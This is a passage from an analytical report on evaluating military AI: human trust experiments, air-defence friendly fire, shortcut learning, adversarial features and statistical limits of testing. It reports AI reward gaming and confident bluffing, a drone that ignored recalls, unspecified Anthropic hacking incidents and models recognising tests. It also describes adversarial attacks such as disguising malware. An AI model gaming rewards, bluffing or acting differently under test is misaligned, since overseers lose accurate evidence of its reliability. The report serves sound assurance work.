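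The same paper reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials. If the AI was right in about half the trials, people would have rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The 45 percent figure seems to include trials in which people already had the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the source, human or AI, as extensively tested. The description made little difference to the public. In real use, operators should respond to evidence of testing. But in this experiment the "tested" sources were no more accurate than the others, so a reassuring description can increase reliance even when the advice is no better.

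Experienced personnel may be warier of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments that used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias, and the difference disappeared when they gave participants more detailed information.

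A lower approval rate is under-reliance only if the AI's recommendations deserved more approval. The gap's disappearance also doesn't prove that explanations improved anyone's judgement. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, but Razin and Alexander cite research in which even fake explanations raised trust by making the system appear transparent. A better test would give participants explanations for both right and wrong recommendations, and check whether they approved more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones.

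An Australian experiment came close to this. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated an AI's, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference.

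In one of the two sets of clips, participants made many more wrong decisions when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle, so correct labels could have prevented many errors. The researchers had warned participants that the labels might be wrong, so participants may have ignored them altogether. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

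None of these experiments found that military personnel simply do what an AI recommends. But all of them were short, and an operator may become complacent only after months of the machine being nearly always right. Evidence from the field is disputed. One reader of Schneier's blog contrasted the Israeli result with reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

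The experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas crews normally check each other's work. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper ones. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked to each other less before deciding. Automation can therefore weaken the check that colleagues provide on each other's decisions.

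### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems show both kinds of failure in war. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis track aircraft and missiles by radar, and can fire automatically or wait for a person to approve. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the Army taught its crews to favour the machine, while the Navy taught its own to favour human judgement.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to crews' confidence in it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a person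 approved firing on a misidentified aircraft.

Razin and Alexander say that the crews had time to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but had learned to trust the system rather than question it. The crews over-relied on a system that also lacked robustness, and testing was part of the problem. Before the war, the Army had tested Patriot with a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features that had never appeared in the tests.

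In the Aegis case, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. According to CSET, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. In the two-by-two table, this counts as rejecting a correct output, unlike the Patriot case, where the crews accepted a wrong one.

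CSET's conclusion that organisations can build a bias into the way they use a machine is plausible, but these cases can't show how far training was to blame. The accidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars and under different threats. CSET chose them because they were disasters and doesn't count the engagements each service handled correctly, so the cases can't show which approach is safer.

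The evidence about Navy training is also weaker than it looks. CSET illustrates the Navy's scepticism with a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so the manual may reflect lessons from the Vincennes rather than what its crew had learned. The manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction, but adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that followed this advice could distrust its equipment and still shoot down an airliner.

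### How testers measure trust

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes three ways of measuring trust. In questionnaires, people report how much they trust a system. Behavioural measures record what people do, such as how often they take the system's advice. Physiological measures use signals such as brain activity or facial expression to estimate anxiety and vigilance.

Questionnaires are cheap and can show what people want from a system before anyone has built it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers placed more trust in systems that were precise, served non-lethal purposes, kept some human control, and were subject to international oversight. These are stated attitudes, and an officer who says they prefer human control may still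 approve every recommendation when tired.

Behaviour is a more direct measure of reliance, but the reasons for it can be ambiguous. Operators may accept advice because they trust the system, are exhausted, or have a superior who expects it. Physiological signals can be ambiguous too, since a pilot's heart may race because of the manoeuvre rather than doubt about the autopilot.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used both physiological and behavioural measures of pilots' trust in AI. In flight tests around 2021, a pilot sat in the back of an L-29 training jet and worked on a simulated battle. A safety pilot in front carried out an AI's commands by hand, so the AI appeared to be flying the aircraft. Sensors recorded the rear pilot's physical responses, and researchers compared the time the pilot spent on the battle with the time spent looking outside to check on the aircraft. A pilot who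 trusted the AI would presumably look outside less.

Measuring how much a pilot looks outside gauges trust without interrupting the pilot to ask about it. But looking outside less is good only if the AI is flying well. To find out whether the pilot's trust is appropriate, testers would have to make the AI fly badly on some runs and see whether the pilot looks outside more.

### Why a high trust rating proves little

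A trust rating depends on the person giving it as well as the system. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States. Differences between the two countries' AI systems are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

People can also trust a product more than it deserves. Razin and Alexander report that in early 2022 people trusted Tesla more than any other company to develop safe and reliable autonomous vehicles. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add stronger warnings and controls. Sellers benefit from high trust, so Razin and Alexander want testers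 to aim for trust that matches what the system deserves.

A buyer can test for that match by planting known mistakes among a system's recommendations. In the first table, the operator accepted 90 percent of right recommendations and 40 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. An operator who accepted 90 percent of both would have a gap of zero and add no judgement. A questionnaire might not reveal this difference, because both operators could rate the system nine out of ten. Testers should also measure the gap separately for different conditions, because an operator may spot mistakes in clear weather and miss them in fog.

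### Human review at operational speed

Many policies rely on a person to approve what an AI recommends. Critics object that a reviewer can't make up for an unreliable system when decisions come quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness is a design problem, not an operator problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become a formality if recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

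Some arithmetic supports the critics. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI that generates 50 a day. If a proper review takes two hours, reviewing 50 targets a day would take ten officers working ten-hour shifts. A single officer working the same shift would have 12 minutes for each target. Suppose the AI is wrong about 20 percent of the targets, or ten a day. Officers with enough time who caught 80 percent of the mistakes would still approve two wrong targets a day, or about 730 a year. A hurried officer who caught only 20 percent would approve eight a day.

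Pressure also affects what reviewers remember. In the Air Force's DASH-3 planning experiment, people and AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages. According to Breaking Defense, the people were often overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered parts of it when they had to make decisions. A reviewer in that state may be less able to judge a plan than the software that produced it.

One reply is that commanders can often choose the pace. A commander who has two qualified reviewers can limit the system to ten targets a day and give the reviewers sources of information that don't come from the same AI. Far fewer wrong targets also get through review when the system is reliable. If the AI were wrong about only 2 percent of its 50 targets, the unhurried officers would approve one wrong target every five days instead of two a day.

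The reply is convincing for planned strikes, where a target can usually wait for a second opinion, although commanders will be tempted to raise the limit when they have more targets than reviewers. It fails for an incoming missile that will hit in 20 seconds. In that case, people have to decide beforehand where and when the system may fire on its own, and the system has to be reliable enough under those conditions to work without a reviewer.

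## Why machine learning often delivers competence alone

A system that has to fire without waiting for a reviewer needs robustness and good behaviour as well as skill. Machine learning is much better at producing the skill. Five premises explain why:

1. Training rewards a model for its average success on the data that developers supply.
2. Many different models achieve that success about equally well.
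3. Those models behave differently on inputs that the data don't cover.
4. Use in the field reaches such inputs, especially when an opponent is looking for them.
5. The average score doesn't favour the model that behaves well on them.

If all five are true, developers who train and choose models by their average score will get competence on data like their own, but will get robustness only by luck or extra work. This doesn't imply that robust models are impossible. It also doesn't cover some reasons why a model might bluff or disobey, which have more to do with what its developers reward.

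### What the average leaves out

The objective function for a model that learns from labelled examples can be written as a formula. If there are n examples, each with an input x and a correct label y, and ℓ measures how wrong the model f is on one of them, training makes this figure as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum includes only the n examples, so an input that isn't among them has no direct effect on the result, and a rare one has very little. Suppose one training image in 1,000 shows a launcher under camouflage netting. A model that misses all of these loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and can make up for it by doing slightly better on ordinary images. The National Academies committee on safety-critical systems says that learned components fall short of safety standards partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare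 events.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates the problem for military readers with a curve fitted through 11 points. The curve stays near the truth where the points are close together but can stray far from it in a wide gap. A flexible model such as a neural network could swing wildly between one point and the next. The curve still gives an answer in the gap, with no indication that it is a guess.

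Performance can drop suddenly when conditions change. Software that learned drone racing by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second. But according to the National Academies committee, human champions easily outperformed the drones once the track had changed slightly.

### A recogniser that learns the background

Suppose developers have 1,000 pictures of launchers, 950 of them taken in forest, and 1,000 pictures of lorries, 950 of them taken in desert. A model that ignores the vehicle and labels a picture "launcher" whenever it contains trees is right 95 percent of the time. It also scores 95 percent on test pictures from the same collection, because they have the same pattern. In the field, half of each kind of vehicle is in forest and half in desert, so the model is right only 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

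Another model might go by the shape of the vehicle and be right 95 percent of the time everywhere. The developers would see two scores of 95 percent and have no reason to prefer it. If shape were right only 90 percent of the time, because branches or dust sometimes hid the vehicle, they would have a reason to prefer the wrong model:

| What the model goes by | Test pictures | Field pictures |
|---|---|---|
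| Background | 95% | 50% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |

A million more pictures with the same pattern would not change this. But if the developers added enough pictures of launchers in desert and lorries in forest to bring the match between vehicle and background down to 80 percent, the shape model would score higher on the test as well.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the name "shortcuts" to rules, like the background rule, that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. To demonstrate one, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing. It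 had learned to tell stars from moons by their position, which worked just as well as shape in the training pictures.

Practical systems make the same mistake. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the picture, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. If half the scans came from a hospital where 80 percent of patients had pneumonia and half from one where 10 percent did, a model could be right 85 percent of the time by identifying only the hospital.

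Language models take shortcuts too. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a question in which a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", says he can't operate on his own son. Asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, a model answered that the surgeon was his mother. That is the answer to a well-known riddle that doesn't give the surgeon's sex, and the model's training data presumably included many versions of it.

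*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises research suggesting that networks tend to learn easy features rather than those that make up the object. Designers can rule out some shortcuts in advance, but only those they think of. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have used the positions of the stars and moons.

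### Fifty networks from one recipe

In the launcher and lorry examples, the training data either favoured the wrong model or left the choice between models open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the second situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with equally good test scores.

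Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days they stay infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, the rate is also 0.2, so early case counts can't show which pair of values is right. But the standard equations predict that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 5 percent with the second.

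To see whether the same thing happens in image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They also made 30 copies of a larger network already trained on a much bigger set of images. They tested both groups on altered images and on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in each group, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

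| Test images | Standard networks | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard networks' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. This is good evidence for the second and third premises.

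Chance explains only a small part of the failure, though. The average standard network lost 56 percentage points on pixelated images, and choosing the best of the 50 networks would probably recover only about five points. Most of the loss must come from something the networks share. However, D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative, since changing a seed explores only some of the models that training could have produced.

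The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again differing only by chance. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on four familiar types of camera, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type that was absent from their training data. A hospital using the fifth type could have bought either model without knowing whether its confidence figures were reliable.

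### Patterns too faint for people to see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks all rely on patterns in images that people can't see but that help to predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because they raise accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes to the image.

Their definitions use a label y of +1 or −1 and a feature f(x), which is a number calculated from the image:

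- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the most harmful change allowed to each image.

A fragile feature is useful but not robustly useful. To show that such features are enough to learn from, the researchers ran an odd experiment:

1. They took a picture, of a dog for example, and chose another category, such as cat.
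2. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat. A person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled the picture "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

The training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network got 63.3 percent of the ordinary pictures right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing among the ten categories. In a harder version, each category always got the same wrong label, so that every dog might be labelled a cat. A network that relied on the visible animal would have labelled ordinary dogs as cats. The new network still got 43.7 percent right, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns.

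If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the fifth premise is too weak, because a fragile model gets a higher average score whenever fragile patterns raise accuracy. Their account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so they are less alien than they appear, and developers may find it hard to remove one kind without the other. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular model, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. Removing fragile features from the data would therefore not stop every attack.

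### What robustness can cost

Developers can train against attacks directly by changing the formula. For each example, they look for the change δ that does the most harm within a set limit, and train the model on the result:

robust loss = (1/n) × Σ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that training a model to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs often lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, and proved that in some tasks this loss is unavoidable. In their artificial task, each item has one strong clue to its label and many weak ones. The strong clue is right 95 percent of the time, and a small change can't reverse it. With 10,000 weak clues, each right about 51 percent of the time, averaging cancels out most of the noise and gives the right label about 99.9 percent of the time. But an attacker who shifts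 every weak clue slightly can reverse the average, reducing its accuracy to about 0.1 percent.

The researchers proved a limit for any model on this task. If the strong clue is right with probability p, then:

accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × error rate without attack

When p is 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a model that is 99 percent accurate without an attack can be at most 19 percent accurate under one, and a 96 percent accurate model can reach at most 76 percent.

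This happens because the strong clue misleads in 5 percent of items. A model that errs on only 1 percent of all items must get at least four fifths of these misleading items right, which it can do only by following the weak clues when they disagree with the strong one. An attack on a normal item creates the same disagreement, so the model again follows the weak clues and gets the item wrong. A model that uses only the strong clue is 95 percent accurate with or without an attack.

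Whether those few points of accuracy are worth giving up depends on the threat. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a CSET brief, describes a hypothetical choice between a self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles and one that crashes once in 100,000 miles but is harder to fool. Most buyers should choose the first unless attacks are common.

The theorem applies only to tasks where the most predictive clues are fragile. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training could raise ordinary accuracy when training data were few. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar artificial task in which a model can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training doesn't find it. Still, the trade-off is common in practice. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites several studies that found it, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) calls it typical.

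Lower accuracy on the supplied data can also come with higher accuracy on other data. Cosmologists train models on simulated universes and hope that they will work on the real one. *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE* (2025) reports that making a model more robust increased its errors on the two simulations it was trained on but reduced them on two unfamiliar ones. Beyond a certain point, more robustness increased the errors on the unfamiliar simulations again. An air force that trains a recogniser on simulated images is in much the same position, and would be unwise to choose a model by its score on those images.

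### Rewards that miss the goal

The recogniser that learned backgrounds was at least rewarded for right answers, but developers of chatbots, agents and drones often can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it. For example, the developers of the hypothetical drone that ignored late recalls had rewarded it for hits.

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model learns this preference, so the chatbot can raise its score more by sounding sure than by being right.

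Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.3 points for a confident tone. An unsure chatbot then gains 0.3 points by dropping "I think", whether or not its answer is right. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would only reinforce this habit. In contrast, developers can often remove a shortcut with more varied examples.

Chatbots tend to sound as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedging was only a weak sign of error, with a discrimination score of 0.56, little better than guessing. Raters' preferences could explain this, but so could an inability in the models to detect their own errors.

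### Why guessing pays

The way developers score models also encourages bluffing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student in an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so the student should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded models this way.

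"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why models make things up. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. It can learn spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, a model's error rate on facts like birthdays after this first stage should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if every document is correct. Later training should teach it to say "I don't know", but the scoring discourages this.

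They propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. With a penalty of L points, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L), which is 75 percent for a penalty of 3. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial systems that look up documents before they answer, using a penalty of 4, which puts the threshold at 80 percent.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 25 right, while another gets 22 right and 6 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 72. The first has higher accuracy, but if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the first scores −200 and the second scores 4. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report a similar contrast between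 two OpenAI models. On a set of factual questions, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

The same paper tested how scoring affects a developer's choices. The researchers had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the method beat the ordinary models at every penalty. (With no penalty, the models chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

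This is convincing evidence that accuracy scores reward guessing, but weaker evidence that the scores are the main reason models guess, because companies don't have to choose models by accuracy alone. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained often. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

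### Whether larger models escape the problem

One objection to the fourth premise is that a model trained on enough data will meet few truly new inputs. Scale does help a great deal. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, the larger networks were right on 52 percent of the photographs in unusual settings, twice as often as the standard ones. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 also supports the objection for ordinary changes. Most of the agents that Princeton tested kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed.

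But larger collections still contain shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues argue that making a dataset many times larger doesn't remove its systematic biases. The million extra pictures of launchers in forests, for example, would have the same bias as the originals. The larger networks' results also still varied by chance, by almost 2 percentage points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

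Scale has helped AI systems least in resisting attacks. More capable language models were not reliably harder to break in AISI's tests, and superhuman Go programs still lose to opponents who have studied them. The fourth premise is therefore weaker than it was for ordinary use, but it is still strong when someone is looking for failures.

Another objection challenges the fifth premise. Models that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too, so the average score may select good models after all. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies that found this, and their own table fits this pattern, since the larger networks beat the standard ones in every row.

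The pattern is strong between different designs but weak within a single design. When the researchers compared copies of the same network, ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on altered images. They found much the same with 1,000 formulas that predicted eye pressure from slightly different sets of genetic markers. The formulas did about equally well on British people, and their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other backgrounds. A buyer can therefore reasonably use the average score to reject a poor design, but not to choose between good candidates. Even between designs, better accuracy needn't mean that everything else improves, as Princeton's results for Google's models showed.

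### Training models to be honest

The first premise also looks out of date for language models. Besides rewarding right answers, developers now train models to admit uncertainty, follow rules and refuse harmful requests, and this clearly changes behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, its newer models broke fewer rules. In the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, the four leading models abstained more often when the stated reward for abstaining was higher.

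But they didn't abstain enough. When the stakes were equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, telling them to answer only above a stated level of confidence. When that level was 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91 percent. But with that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent made almost no difference to how often they abstained. The models were responding to the wording of the prompt and hardly at all to the required confidence. A tester who saw only the 91 percent rate might have concluded that the models were very careful.

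Moon then trained one of the models to follow the required confidence level stated in the prompt. It didn't do so consistently at levels it hadn't been trained on, and it stopped abstaining when he added one line to the prompt. A version trained on four levels instead of two answered less often as the required confidence rose, but it still failed a test he had set in advance.

The models were small, and the training experiment used only one of them, so the results may not hold for leading models. But the results suggest that the five premises also apply to honesty. Training for honesty uses a limited set of examples, and a model can fit those examples without learning the rule behind them. Anthropic's hacking incidents are consistent with this, since the company had trained its models to behave well and the serious misbehaviour appeared in a combination of circumstances that its earlier tests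 had not included.

### Scarce data, secrecy and opponents who adapt

Developers of military systems face all these problems with less data. Suppose they have 20 pictures, ten of a new enemy launcher and ten of other vehicles, and their network can detect a million irrelevant details that are either present or absent, such as a bright corner or a slanting shadow. If each detail has a 50% chance of appearing in any picture, the chance that a particular detail matches all 20 labels is about one in a million. The developers should therefore expect about one detail to match by luck, and the network could learn it instead of the launcher. With 40 pictures, the chance of any such match would be about one in a million.

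Real pictures are worse training data than a random sample would be, because many are likely to come from the same few places. Ten photographs of a launcher at one parade show the same road, weather and fresh paint. Developers can add simulated pictures, but these may introduce other shortcuts.

Secrecy makes some of this harder. If the pictures are classified, fewer outside researchers can look for shortcuts in them, and a unit that discovers a failure may not be able to warn others that use a similar model. Secrecy also makes the model harder to attack, but how much harder depends on the kind of attack. An enemy needs access to a particular network to exploit a blind spot specific to it. But if the attack exploits fragile features of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues describe, the enemy can train a network on its own pictures of the same vehicles and develop an attack on that network that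 has a fair chance of working on the secret one.

An opponent also changes the inputs the model receives in use. In the launcher and lorry case, accuracy fell to 50 percent because the vehicles were spread evenly between forest and desert. An enemy who worked out the recogniser's rule could park every launcher in the desert, and the recogniser would miss them all.

Hoffman describes a real attack of this kind on antivirus software that used machine learning. Researchers found that the model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they added those sequences to malicious files, the software let the files through.

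Such attacks can make the model that is more accurate on ordinary files the worse choice. Suppose one antivirus model misses 1 percent of ordinary malicious files but every disguised one, while a more robust model misses 5 percent of both. The robust model is better once disguised files make up more than about 4 percent of attacks. Their share in past records might be well below that, but it will rise as soon as attackers learn that the disguise works.

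Hoffman thinks this pressure is greater in cybersecurity than for autonomous weapons, because attackers can probe a network constantly, while battles are occasional and weapons change more slowly. The difference is probably smaller for cheap drones that fly every day, since an enemy can see which targets they miss and copy whatever hid those targets.

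## How much evidence is enough to field a system

Someone has to decide whether a system is good enough to use, however many faults testers find. The National Academies committee on safety-critical systems contrasts 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a required error rate of one in a billion. Although the gap is alarming, the two numbers have different units and can't be compared directly.

The 97 percent comes from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet, and is the share of images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. With a single guess, it was right about 84 percent of the time. The committee gives no unit for the one in a billion. In aviation it usually means one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) count "demands", which are occasions when the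 system has to act.

It matters a lot whether errors are counted per image or per hour. A car that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour. If it got one in a billion of them wrong, it would make a mistake about every 28,000 hours, far more often than once in a billion hours. But a single wrong image rarely causes a crash, because the car photographs the same pedestrian many times as it approaches. If its errors were independent, a recogniser that is wrong 3 percent of the time would get ten images in a row wrong about six times in 10 quadrillion. In practice they aren't independent, because an odd costume that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide them in the next. So there is a real gap, but measuring it requires knowing how often image errors lead to accidents.

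### What a run of clean trials supports

Testers often have a record with no failures in it and want to know how low a failure rate it supports. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

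| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 3 million | Below one in a million |
| 3 billion | Below one in a billion |

The same rule applies to hours of operation, so showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would need about 34 years to reach that total.

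A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers who see one need about 474 trials to support a rate below 1 percent. If they fix the fault, they have to restart the count, because the repaired system is a new system. Even a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the 1 percent limit, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials.

The number of trials needed depends on how much harm a failure would do and how often the system will run. An air force that flies 2,000 drone missions a year and will tolerate one wrongful attack a decade needs a failure rate below one in 20,000. Demonstrating that rate would take 60,000 missions without a wrongful attack, or 30 years of flying. For a program that sorts maintenance records with a clerk checking its work, 300 trials without a failure might be plenty.

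### When the count stops being valid

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble actual use, that they are independent, that the system stays the same and that testers notice every failure. Machine learning makes all four assumptions doubtful.

If all 300 clean flights took place in clear weather and a fifth of real missions involve fog, the flights provide no evidence about how the drone performs in that fifth. The drone could fail every time in fog, so the upper bound on the failure rate for all missions is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8 percent. The problem is worse against an enemy, who will pick the conditions in which the drone fails.

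Independence is also easy to lose. Three hundred landings over ten days count as only ten independent trials if each day's weather determines whether landings succeed, and ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26 percent. If testers notice only half of the failures, the bound from 300 independent trials doubles from 1 to 2 percent. A model that recognises tests breaks the first assumption, and running more trials of the same kind won't fix that.

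Updates may be the hardest problem, because developers make them constantly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability holds only for the exact configuration tested. They recommend that engineers document any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and retest whatever the change affects. If no evidence carries over between updates, a unit that can fly 100 test missions a month and gets a new model every month can never support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 percent.

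Some evidence from testing an old version of a system can carry over to a new one. Testers can run both versions on the same recorded cases and investigate every difference. This is a form of what the Department of Defense manual on operational testing calls differential testing. If the versions disagree on only 12 of 10,000 cases, the testers can study all 12. They still won't know what the new version does on unrecorded cases.

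### Testing harder instead of longer

Three billion hours is too long to wait, so testers look for ways to learn more from each hour. Pan and colleagues borrow a method from engineers who run light bulbs too hot so that the bulbs fail sooner. AI testers can run more tasks in a given time, make the inputs worse, or make the surroundings harsher. For an agent, that could mean planting false entries in its memory or making its tools crash.

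Stress testing can save much time if testers know which conditions cause failures. Suppose a vehicle fails only in dense fog, which makes up one hour in 1,000. An overall rate of one failure per billion hours then corresponds to one per million foggy hours, so testers need three million hours in fog instead of three billion in all weather. A simulator might be able to run that many. But the calculation depends on knowing how common fog is, on the simulator reproducing it accurately, and on the vehicle never failing in other weather. Stress tests are therefore better at finding faults than at showing that a failure rate is low.

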